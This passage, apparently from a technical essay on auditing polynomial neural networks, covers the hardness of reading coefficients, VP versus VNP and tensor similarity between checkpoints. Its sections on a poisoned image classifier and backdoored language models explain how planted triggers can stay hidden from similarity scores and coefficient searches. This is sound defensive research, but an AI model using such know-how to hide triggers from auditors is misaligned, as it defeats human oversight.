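where the sum runs over all n! orderings of the inputs. This quantity is the permanent of A. Fournier, Malod and Mengel (2011), in *Monomials in arithmetic circuits*, credit the observation that it appears as a coefficient to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

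For n = 1,024, ten layers suffice. The network has 1,023 neurons and about a million adjustable weights, all in the first layer. Its coefficient for x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₂₄ is a sum of 1,024! products, and 1,024! has 2,640 digits. Some other coefficients are easy to compute. For example, x₁¹⁰²⁴ arises only if we take x₁ from every bracket, so its coefficient is the product of the 1,024 weights in the first column.

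A sum with that many terms can still be easy to compute. The determinant of A adds up the same products, but with a minus sign on half of them, so for n = 2 it is ad − bc. Gaussian elimination computes it in about n³ steps by subtracting multiples of one row from another, which leaves the determinant unchanged. This method fails for the permanent because subtracting rows can change it. If both rows of a matrix are (1, 1), subtracting the first from the second leaves the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The determinant is 0 before and after, but the permanent falls from 2 to 0.

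### Why single tensor entries are easy

The difficulty comes from summing over orderings. The global tensor of a stack of layers records which input goes into which slot, so for this network its entry at position (1, 2, …, n) is the single product A[1, 1] · A[2, 2] · … · A[n, n]. An auditor can compute any single entry quickly, however large the tensor is, by fixing the inputs at the leaves of the tree and working upwards. But the polynomial doesn't depend on the order of the factors, so the corresponding coefficient is the sum of n! such entries.

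The same contrast holds for circuits in general. *New Algorithms and Hard Instances for Non-Commutative Computation* (2014) gives an algorithm for the case where x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ count as different terms. It finds the coefficient of a term with d factors in about d³ steps per operation in the circuit. Each operation can contribute only an unbroken stretch of the term, such as x₂x₃x₄, so the algorithm has to track only about d²/2 stretches. When order doesn't matter, an operation can contribute any subset of the factors, and d different factors have 2ᵈ subsets.

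### Counting is harder than finding

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a problem in NP. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P.

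Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent of a matrix is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1. Suppose entry (i, j) is 1 if person i can do job j and 0 otherwise. The permanent then counts the ways to assign n people to n jobs, one each. Counting these assignments is hard even though finding one is easy. *Approximating Multilinear Monomial Coefficients and Maximum Multilinear Monomials in Multivariate Polynomials* (Chen and Fu, 2010) uses Valiant's result to show that computing the coefficient of a product of distinct inputs is #P-hard, even for a plain product of sums like the network above.

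An auditor might settle for knowing whether a coefficient is zero, since that would show whether the polynomial contains the interaction. Fournier and colleagues show that this is also hard. Subtracting d · x₁x₂⋯xₙ from the product network's output, for any whole number d, changes the coefficient to perm(A) − d, which is zero exactly when the permanent equals d. A fast test for zero could therefore check any proposed value of the permanent.

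Approximation helps only in special cases. If every weight in the product of sums is 0 or 1, a randomised algorithm can estimate the coefficient to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. One more bilinear layer at the bottom of the network allows each bracket to contain up to three terms, each a product of up to two inputs. Chen and Fu prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can then approximate the coefficient to within any factor, unless P = NP. Such an approximation would be zero exactly when the coefficient is, and deciding whether the coefficient is zero is already NP-hard. Trained networks also have negative weights, so large positive and negative products can nearly cancel, which can't happen when all weights are 0 or 1.

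### VP and VNP

These results concern algorithms on ordinary computers, which can inspect the digits of a number. Valiant also posed the question in a purely algebraic form. According to the survey *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024), he introduced two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, as analogues of P and NP.

VP contains families of polynomials, with one polynomial for each n, whose number of variables, degree and smallest circuit size all grow no faster than a fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP because Berkowitz found a way to compute it without the divisions used in Gaussian elimination. VNP contains the polynomials we get by summing a polynomial in VP over every assignment of 0 or 1 to some of its variables. The sum may have exponentially many terms, but each is easy to compute.

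Ryser's formula from 1963 shows that the permanent is in VNP. Write P(e) for the output of the product network when every input is 0 or 1, and |e| for the number of ones. Then

perm(A) = Σ (−1)ⁿ⁻|ᵉ| · P(e)

where the exponent of −1 is n − |e|, the number of zeros, and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 2 this gives

P(1, 1) − P(1, 0) − P(0, 1) + P(0, 0) = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

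*Waring Rank, Parameterized and Exact Algorithms* (Pratt, 2018) uses the formula to extract a coefficient from a polynomial by evaluating the polynomial. This takes 2ⁿ evaluations, far fewer than n! but still infeasible for n = 1,024.

Valiant also proved that the permanent is the hardest polynomial in VNP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) states that we can obtain any family in VNP by filling in the entries of a somewhat larger permanent with variables and constants. The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus are the same. This exception doesn't matter here because network weights are ordinary numbers.

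*When Are Monomial Symmetric Polynomials Hard?* (2026) uses the standard theorem that VNP is closed under taking coefficients. The permanent is therefore the worst case for an auditor. If it had polynomial-size circuits, so would the coefficients of every family of polynomial networks whose size and degree grow polynomially.

### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies that no polynomial in n bounds the number of operations an algebraic circuit needs to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix.

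| Proof | Minimum circuit size |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) |
| OpenAI | 2 to the power c(log n)^(5/4) |

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives both bounds and describes them as more than polynomial but less than exponential. A fixed power nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and both exponents in the table grow faster than log n, so both bounds eventually exceed nᵏ for every k.

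Earlier results were much weaker. Researchers had ruled out polynomial-size circuits for the permanent only when the circuit's depth stays fixed as n grows. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026), which predates the two proofs, reports that the best lower bound on general circuits for any explicit polynomial in t variables was about t log t.

The blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, outlines Anthropic's argument, which has two cases. One compares ranks, and the other uses diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

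The result means that an auditor can't use a fixed sequence of polynomially many additions and multiplications to compute the coefficient of x₁x₂⋯xₙ from the weights of an arbitrary product network. The recursion that computes the size of a global tensor from Gram matrices is such a sequence, so no similar recursion exists for coefficients in general. Rewriting the permanent as a determinant won't help either, because the size of the matrix would have to grow faster than any power of n.

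### What the proofs leave open

The bounds describe growth, and they are tiny at realistic sizes. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, Anthropic's bound for n = 1,024 would be about three million operations, or three per weight. The best known method takes roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ operations, a number with 309 digits. The theorem doesn't determine where the true number of operations lies between the two.

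The proofs also cover only algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, whereas a computer program can also compare two numbers, look at individual digits and choose its next step accordingly. Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply that #P problems are hard for ordinary (Boolean) computation. If P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm can compute permanents, because an algorithm that counts solutions also reveals whether there are any. But P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and Fortnow considers a solution far out of reach.

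These theorems also do not describe the networks that training produces. They rule out a method that works for every matrix A, but many matrices are easy. For example, if every row equals (a₁, …, aₙ), the coefficient is n! · a₁a₂⋯aₙ. Training may tend to produce easy cases, as it seems to have done in Dooms and colleagues' three-layer network, which behaved much like a polynomial of degree two. But that is one small network. Nobody has proved that training generally avoids the hard cases, and someone who sets the weights by hand can certainly build a hard case.

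### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but it wouldn't show that these problems take exponential time. To argue for exponential time, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that mention three variables each.

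In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic then published its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm runs in time about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), ignoring constants in the exponent and polynomial factors. This exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, so the counting version of the hypothesis is false too.

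Hardness claims that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, although, as Fortnow notes, their conclusions may still be true. We can no longer argue that computing coefficients takes exponential time on the grounds that counting the solutions of 3-SAT does. However, the new algorithm hasn't made permanents any easier to compute. A month after the refutation, Aaronson still gave about 2ⁿ as the best known upper bound on the time required.

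Claims that rest on P ≠ NP are unaffected. These include Chen and Fu's result on approximation and the inference from NP-hardness that no efficient algorithm can compute tensor rank or maximise a polynomial in general. The lower bounds for algebraic circuits don't depend on any conjecture. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

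### Interactions between a few inputs

An auditor can still read the coefficients of terms that involve only a few inputs. To find the coefficient of x₁x₂⋯xₖ, the auditor sets all the other inputs to zero, which removes every term that contains any of them. If the remaining terms all have exactly k factors, the signed sum in Ryser's formula gives the coefficient after 2ᵏ runs of the network.

Using inputs of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 halves the number of runs. For k = 2, the coefficient is ½(f(1, 1) − f(1, −1)), where f is the network's output. Pratt proves that 2ᵏ⁻¹ runs is the minimum for any exact method that uses only the outputs. An auditor who also has the weights might need fewer.

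Most deep networks also have terms with more or fewer than k factors, such as x₁²x₂. We can separate them by multiplying every input by an extra variable t and carrying the powers of t through the calculation, discarding any above tᵏ. The terms with k factors are the ones multiplied by tᵏ. Each run then takes longer, but only by a factor that grows as k². If we ignore that factor and suppose that one run takes a thousandth of a second, the total times are as follows.

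| Inputs in the term | Runs (2ᵏ) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.004 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |

Given the weights, one can also work through the circuit operation by operation, discarding every term in which an input appears more than once. Chen and Fu show that this takes about 3ᵏ steps per operation and gives the coefficients of all 2ᵏ products of distinct inputs at once.

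The number of runs needed to read a term's coefficient depends much more on how many different inputs the term contains than on its degree. In the ten-layer product network, the term x₁⁵¹²x₂⁵¹² has degree 1,024, but reading its coefficient with Pratt's formula for general terms takes only 513 runs.

All this assumes that the auditor knows which inputs to check. A network with 768 inputs has 294,528 pairs of inputs and about 75 million triples, so checking every pair is easy and checking every triple may be feasible. But there are about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. If a backdoor responds only to a particular set of ten inputs, computing its coefficient takes about a second, but an auditor who had no information about which ten to check would never reach it.

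Low-degree coefficients can also be uninformative. They describe the network well when the inputs are close to zero, where high powers are negligible, but not necessarily elsewhere. A ten-layer network without biases or residual connections has no low-degree terms.

### Testing equality with random inputs

We can check whether two networks compute the same polynomial by comparing their outputs on a few random inputs, without computing all their coefficients. If the networks differ, subtracting one output from the other gives a non-zero polynomial of some degree d. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if we choose each input variable at random from a set of N numbers, this polynomial is zero with probability at most d/N. With a single variable, the lemma follows from the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

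For example, (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ both compute XOR when the inputs are zeros and ones. Their difference is

x₁² − x₁ + x₂² − x₂

which has degree two. If we choose only between 0 and 1, then N = 2 and the lemma gives a useless bound of 1. Choosing from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 lowers the bound to 2/1,000. The actual probability is one in a million, since the difference is zero only at (1, 1).

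For two networks of degree 1,024, choosing each input at random from 2³⁰ numbers (about a billion) makes the chance of missing a difference at most one in a million. A second random input reduces it to at most one in a trillion. The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding could hide a small difference or create a false one. Exact outputs could have thousands of digits, but Chukhin and colleagues note that working with remainders after division by a random prime can keep the numbers short.

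If the outputs on random inputs differ, the networks are different, but if the outputs match, there is a small chance that the networks still differ. Nobody knows how to remove the randomness efficiently, and the best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time.

The lemma works because two polynomials that agree throughout a region, however small, agree everywhere. Two ReLU networks can agree throughout a region and still differ elsewhere. The two-neuron XOR network, for example, outputs 0 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so nobody could distinguish it from a network that always outputs 0 by testing only inputs from that half of the plane.

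An auditor can also use random inputs to answer other yes-or-no questions about a polynomial network. One is whether an output depends on x₁, which the auditor can test by comparing the network with a copy in which x₁ is always 0. Another is whether k inputs ever appear together in a term. For this test, the auditor gives every input a random value and then runs the network 2ᵏ times, setting a different subset of the k inputs to 0 each time. The signed sum of the outputs, as in Ryser's formula, cancels every term that lacks at least one of the k inputs. If the sum is not zero, some term contains all k inputs. This test covers terms of every degree, unlike the search for one coefficient.

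Adding a backdoor to a polynomial network changes its output on almost every input, if only slightly, but so does any harmless update. A test for exact equality would flag both without distinguishing them. It is more useful for checking that a rewritten network, such as one with redundant neurons merged, still computes the same function.

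## Comparing two networks by their weights

A test for equality shows only whether two networks differ, and after almost any update they do. An auditor usually wants to know how large the change was and which outputs it affected. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity for this purpose. It is a number between −1 and 1, calculated from the weights of two polynomial networks without running either. A value of 1 means the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. Values below 1 are harder to interpret, especially for deep networks.

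### The cosine of the angle between two tensors

To get the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, we multiply them entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Applied directly to weights, it is an unreliable measure of whether two networks compute the same function. Suppose a layer adds the outputs of two neurons, which compute x₁² and x₂² and have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the list of input weights changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and these two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.

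Tensor similarity compares the layers' tensors rather than their weights directly. A layer's tensor is a sum over its neurons, so their order doesn't matter, and any rescaling within a neuron cancels. Different interaction matrices can still give the same output, so we symmetrise them before comparing.

For a single output with symmetric interaction matrices P and Q in the two networks,

similarity = ⟨P, Q⟩ / (‖P‖ · ‖Q‖)

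The inner product ⟨P, Q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖P‖ is the square root of ⟨P, P⟩. If the networks have several outputs, we add up the inner products for all of the outputs before dividing.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨P, Q⟩ is at most ‖P‖ · ‖Q‖, with equality only if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Each symmetric matrix corresponds to exactly one polynomial, so for a single layer the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The positive factor never changes which class has the highest score. It does matter when checking a limit on the output, but the auditor can find it from the ratio of ‖P‖ to ‖Q‖.

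For example, (x₁ − x₂)² has the matrix P with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and x₁² + x₂² has the matrix Q with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then ⟨P, Q⟩ = 2, ⟨P, P⟩ = 4 and ⟨Q, Q⟩ = 2, so

similarity = 2 / √(4 × 2) ≈ 0.71

### Averages over Gaussian inputs

We can relate a value like 0.71 to what the networks do by multiplying their outputs and averaging the product over many inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use inputs whose entries are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Isserlis' theorem then gives the exact average without sampling.

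By the theorem, the average of a product of such variables is the number of ways to divide the factors into pairs so that each pair contains two copies of the same variable. The four factors of x₁⁴ can be paired in three ways, all of which count, so the average is 3. The factors of x₁²x₂² can also be paired in three ways, but only one counts, so the average is 1.

The product of two quadratic outputs has four factors, two from each network. One of the three pairings matches each network's factors with each other, and the other two match factors across the networks. Therefore

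average of (xᵀPx)(xᵀQx) = 2⟨P, Q⟩ + tr(P) · tr(Q)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example both traces are 2, so the average product is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. The average squares of the two outputs are 12 and 8. Using these averages in place of the inner products gives a similarity of 8 / √(12 × 8) ≈ 0.82. This version is the Gaussian metric.

The same reasoning works for higher degrees. If A and B are fully symmetric tensors with four input indices, the average is

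24⟨A, B⟩ + 72⟨τA, τB⟩ + 9⟨τ²A, τ²B⟩

where τ sets two input indices equal and sums over them. The coefficients count pairings and add up to 105, the number of ways to divide eight factors into pairs. These formulas assume that every input is random, so they need adjusting for networks with biases, where one input is always 1.

Plain tensor similarity uses only the inner product in the first term. It can differ greatly from the Gaussian similarity, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it a very tight approximation in an online summary. Suppose one network sums the squares of the first 384 of 768 inputs, and another sums the squares of the last 384. Their matrices have no non-zero entries in the same positions, so the plain similarity is 0. The Gaussian similarity is 0.995, because both outputs are close to 384 for almost every Gaussian input. An auditor checking whether the networks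 respond to the same inputs would learn more from the plain score here. For single-layer networks, both scores equal 1 in exactly the same cases.

### Does the guarantee survive in deep networks?

To compare two multi-layer networks, the auditor needs the inner product of their global tensors. The layer-by-layer recursion for Gram matrices computes it, with one network's weights on the left of each product and the other's on the right. Both networks must have the same arrangement of layers.

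However, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately rather than the global tensor, which preserves only one direction of the guarantee. If the score is 1, the global tensors are proportional, and so are the functions. But two networks that compute the same function can score less than 1.

For example, a network can compute x₁²(x₁ − x₂)² by multiplying x₁² by (x₁ − x₂)² or by squaring x₁(x₁ − x₂). The symmetric matrix for x₁(x₁ − x₂) has rows (1, −½) and (−½, 0). Its inner products with the matrices for (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁² are 2 and 1, so the two global tensors have an inner product of 2 × 1 = 2. Their squared sizes are 2.5 and 2.25. The similarity is therefore

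2 / √(2.5 × 2.25) ≈ 0.84

even though the outputs are equal for every input.

The counterexample to unique weights that Usevich and colleagues found gives an even lower similarity score. Both of its networks output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², but one computes the second output by squaring x₁² − x₂², while the other subtracts the square of 2x₁x₂ from the first output. The matrix for x₁² − x₂² has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and its inner products with the matrices for x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ are both 0. The similarity for this output is therefore 0, although both networks always compute the same value for it. The similarity for both outputs together is 0.41.

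A low score between two deep networks therefore does not prove that they behave differently. An auditor can find out whether they do by running both on a few random inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their metric turns measuring similarity into "a solved algebraic problem", which is accurate for one layer but too strong for several.

Such pairs of networks may be rare. If a function determines a network's weights up to the order and scaling of its neurons, then networks that compute the same function always have equal global tensors and a score of 1. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that this holds for almost all weights in the architectures their theorem covers. They have proved only that the number of weight settings that compute the same function is finite, not counting reordered or rescaled copies, and those settings may have different tensors. *Linear Independence of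 Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves a stronger result, but only for activations of high degree, which excludes bilinear layers. The problem is also small for neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a network during training), since nearly equal weights give nearly equal tensors.

The Gaussian average avoids the problem because it depends only on the outputs. But it pairs inputs from different branches of the tree, and the number of pairings rises from 3 for one bilinear layer to 105 for two and about two million for three.

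### Forgetting and relearning a digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested tensor similarity on a change they had made themselves. They trained a classifier on about 73,000 greyscale SVHN images of house-number digits. The classifier had one bilinear layer with 256 neurons and no biases or normalisation, so the full guarantee applies.

The researchers first trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added 5 to 9 one at a time. Later they removed the 9s from the training data, which made the network forget them, and then put them back. In a control stage, they continued training on unchanged data. Each stage was 20 passes through the data, and validation accuracy reached 83–85% in every stage.

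Tensor similarity split the checkpoints into those trained with 9s and those trained without. After the 9s were removed, the network resembled the version from before it had learned them. The control stage stayed in the same group as the stage before the removal, so extra training alone did not produce the split. In a separate comparison of each digit's interaction matrices, the drop in similarity occurred almost entirely in the matrix for the 9. Two other measures, the cosine of the raw weights and a standard comparison of the networks' outputs, gave much weaker signals.

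The researchers also used subtraction to isolate the effect of learning a digit. They trained a second network of the same design from a different random start and on different images, first without 9s and then with them. They then subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one, which left the change that came with learning the 9. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot the 9 and rose when it relearned the digit. An auditor might use the same procedure to look for a known behaviour in a new network, although this experiment covers only one digit in one small architecture.

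### Memorising sums and then learning to add

In another experiment, researchers trained a bilinear network with 64 neurons on modular addition. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training pairs first and learn a general rule much later, which researchers call grokking.

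The general rule treats numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. Bilinear layers are well suited to this, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

is a difference of two products. The researchers tracked which frequencies of these waves appeared in the weights. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, memorisation and the final solution. It also registered later changes in the frequencies, after the network had begun to generalise.

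Someone comparing two such networks might care more about whether the networks use the same method than whether they compute exactly the same function. Two networks could both add angles but use different frequencies, and their tensors might then differ considerably. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies the looser question of whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring polynomial weights.

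### Detecting a planted trigger

The most relevant test for auditing is the backdoor experiment, in which the network was poisoned to classify images with a small black diamond as 9 without losing accuracy on clean images. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the poisoning. Their separation score is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the poisoning, minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A score of 0 means the measure doesn't distinguish the two groups.

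| What they compared | What the auditor needs | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | Both sets of weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | Both sets of weights | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the output "9" | Both sets of weights and the affected class | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | The trigger | 0.62 |

The first score is low because the poisoned network treats clean images much as it did before. The last score is high because the network's response to the diamond has changed, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to run this comparison. The cosine of the raw weights does show a change, and the researchers call it a decent baseline for this experiment in their online summary. However, it also counts weight differences that don't affect the output.

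Whole-tensor similarity separates the groups better and needs no images. Restricting it to the output for 9 nearly doubles the separation, because the other nine outputs no longer dilute the change. The researchers chose 9 because they had planted the backdoor there, but an auditor could easily calculate all ten scores. Class 4 had also changed, which one of the researchers attributed to its resemblance to 9.

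These scores show that the network changed but not whether the change was malicious, since harmless training on new data would also alter the tensor. The scores also don't reveal the trigger. To look for it, an auditor could subtract the old interaction matrix for 9 from the new one and check whether the leading eigenvectors of the difference look like a diamond. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate change detection more thoroughly than they demonstrate which components caused the changes.

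Comparing weights can also expose backdoors in ordinary transformers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored language models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Unlike tensor similarity, however, this method depends on the order of the hidden units. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were false.

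### A two-layer language model

To test the method on a deeper network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used their language model with two layers of bilinear attention. They trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and saved 101 checkpoints, with more of them early in training. They then compared every pair of checkpoints using tensor similarity and four other measures.

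Tensor similarity showed distinct periods of training with sharp transitions between them. The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict the last token of common short sequences kept changing through most of training, so there was real change to detect. The researchers did not investigate what happened at the transitions.

One of the four other measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. If plain tensor similarity closely approximated the Gaussian average in this model, the two should have shown similar patterns, but they didn't. This may be because the plain score omits most of the terms in the Gaussian formula, or because some of the change was in the layerwise tensors but not in the function. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical for a small transformer, but it doesn't establish that every transition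 was a change in behaviour.

### How much can a score near 1 hide?

A score of exactly 1 rules out any difference between the two networks except a positive factor. A score slightly below 1 rules out much less, because it describes an average over inputs.

Let f be a network's output, scaled so that f² averages 1 over Gaussian inputs. Suppose an update changes the output to

f(x) + 0.01 · ((v·x)² − 1) / √2

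where v is a direction of length 1. For Gaussian inputs, (v·x)² − 1 has an average of 0, and its square has an average of 2. Dividing by √2 therefore gives it the same size as f, and multiplying by 0.01 makes the added term 1% of that size. Suppose too that the added term is orthogonal to f, meaning that their product averages 0. The Gaussian similarity between the old and new networks is then

1 / √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995

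But on an input where v·x = 50, the output shifts by 0.01 × 2,499 / √2, or about 17.7, which is nearly 18 times the typical size of f.

Such an input can have an ordinary length. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a Gaussian input with that many entries typically has a length of about √3,072 ≈ 55. Its direction is unusual, because most of its length lies along v. The chance that a random Gaussian input has v·x above 50 is about 1 in 10⁵⁴⁵, so these inputs contribute almost nothing to the average, but anyone who knows v can construct one directly.

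Plain tensor similarity has the same weakness. If an interaction matrix has size 1 and we add 0.01vvᵀ orthogonal to it, the similarity is again 0.99995, but the output at v·x = 50 shifts by 25. Higher degrees allow larger shifts. Adding a degree-four polynomial in v·x, also orthogonal to f and 1% of its size, can shift the output by about 12,700.

The Gaussian score bounds how much two networks can differ on most Gaussian inputs. If both networks' outputs are scaled to have a mean square of 1 and their similarity is s, their squared difference averages 2(1 − s). For s = 0.99995 this is 0.0001, so the outputs can differ by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. Bounding the difference on every input requires a separate worst-case calculation.

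Rounding can also hide a small difference between two networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score rounds to exactly 1 if the added term is smaller than about 0.00024 times the size of f. In the quadratic example, a term of that size could still shift the output by about 0.4 at v·x = 50. For a single layer, the auditor can avoid this problem by subtracting the symmetric tensors and examining the difference.

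### The need for a trusted network

Tensor similarity compares two networks, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a single network is safe. The backdoor experiment used checkpoints from before the poisoning as the reference. If the reference network already contained the same backdoor, the score could be 1.

Training a new reference from scratch might not help much, because clean networks also differ from one another. When Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers from different random starts, even the leading eigenvectors had similarities of only 0.8 to 0.9. These differences could hide a small backdoor. The method is therefore better suited to checking an update to a network that the auditor already trusts.

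An auditor can also use the similarity to check a simplified network against the original. If the truncation method of Dooms and colleagues changes the global tensor by at most 10% of its size, the similarity is at least √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. The simplified network then retains most of the original tensor, but it could still omit the response to a rare trigger.

### Gaussian inputs are not images or text

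Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to have similar brightness, whereas the entries of a Gaussian input are independent, so it looks like static. The mismatch is greater for text. A language model's input normally has one token at each position, but a Gaussian input mixes every token in the vocabulary in random positive and negative amounts.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used small networks that find the second-highest of four numbers to test how much the choice of inputs matters. They trained five networks on each of nine input distributions, saved 14 checkpoints of each network, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-highest, so many weights had little effect on the answers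 but still contributed to the tensor.

The test has its own limits. On the six distributions symmetric around zero, the networks were right at most about half the time, because a single bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, and the correct answers for the two are always different. A high correlation across many pairs of checkpoints doesn't show that the score is accurate for any particular pair. The networks also had only four inputs, far fewer than an image has.

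In the online discussion, a commenter objected that a language model's behaviour on random strings would account for a disproportionate share of the measured difference. One of the researchers replied that he considers this an advantage. This is reasonable for an auditor looking for unknown triggers, since a trigger may well look like a random string. But an average over a vast number of strings gives almost no weight to any one of them, so the score may not reveal a trigger even when it is among the inputs.

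The researcher also pointed out that the definition allows other metrics, such as one based on the covariance matrix of a dataset, which records how much each input varies and how inputs vary together. With a covariance matrix C, the Gaussian average for two quadratics becomes

2 tr(PCQC) + tr(PC) · tr(QC)

This makes the score more relevant to ordinary data, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of testing. If a corner pixel is black in every image in the dataset, its variance is zero, and so is every entry of C that involves it. The weights on this pixel then have no effect on the score, even if a trigger in that corner would change the network's output.

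## Computing maxima, averages and attributions of the output

For a single bilinear layer, an auditor can use an eigenvalue calculation to find exactly how high the output can go on its worst input, which a similarity score doesn't measure. The average output and the contribution of each input are just as easy to calculate. In deeper networks, all three calculations are intractable in general, so auditors have to work with small networks, looser bounds or estimates.

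### The largest output of one layer

Take an output whose interaction matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1):

y = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂²

Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If u and v are the components of the input along these two directions, then

y = 3u² − v²

The output y is at most 3(u² + v²), which is 3 times the squared length of the input, and inputs along (1, 1) reach this limit. Among inputs of length at most r, the output ranges from −r² to 3r². In general, the largest output over a ball of radius r around zero is the top eigenvalue times r², or 0 if no eigenvalue is positive.

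### Certifying a decision within a ball

A more common question is whether a small change to a particular input could change the network's decision. The margin, which is the score for one class minus the score for another, is a quadratic with its own interaction matrix. The network will not switch to a rival class as long as the chosen class's margin over that rival stays positive.

Suppose y is such a margin and the input is (1, 1), where y = 6. Could a change of length 1 or less make y negative? In the coordinates u and v, the input is (√2, 0). If the change adds p to u and q to v, then

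y = 3(√2 + p)² − q²

This can be rearranged, with rounded coefficients, as

y = 0.51 + 4.24(p + 1)² + 0.24q² + 1.24(1 − p² − q²)

The two squares are never negative, and neither is the last term as long as the change has length at most 1. The margin therefore stays at or above 0.51, so no such change can alter the decision. The bound is exact, because the margin equals 0.51 at p = −1, q = 0.

Minimising a quadratic over a ball is called a trust-region problem. The only difficulty is finding the multiplier of the last term, here 1.24, which is a search for a single number once we have the eigenvectors. The right multiplier always gives the exact minimum, even when the quadratic curves downwards in some directions. An auditor of a ten-class network solves nine such problems per input, one for each rival class. By varying the radius, the auditor can also find the largest safe radius, which in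 the example is √1.5 ≈ 1.22, the distance from (1, 1) to the nearest point where y = 0.

Biases only add linear terms, which the method can handle. If a linear map comes before the layer, we can multiply it into the interaction matrix, so that the ball limits changes to the pixels themselves.

### Boxes, cubics and quartics

Many robustness checks limit the change to each pixel separately, which makes the set of allowed inputs a box instead of a ball. Maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard. To see why, suppose we want to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let xᵢ be 1 or −1 depending on the group of point i. The number of edges between the groups is the sum of

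½(1 − xᵢxⱼ)

over all edges. A bilinear layer can compute this sum with one neuron per edge. If we let each xᵢ take any value between −1 and 1, the maximum doesn't change, because the sum is linear in each input separately and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. An algorithm that could maximise any bilinear layer's output over a box would therefore solve this problem, known as maximum cut, which is NP-hard. With 784 inputs, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners.

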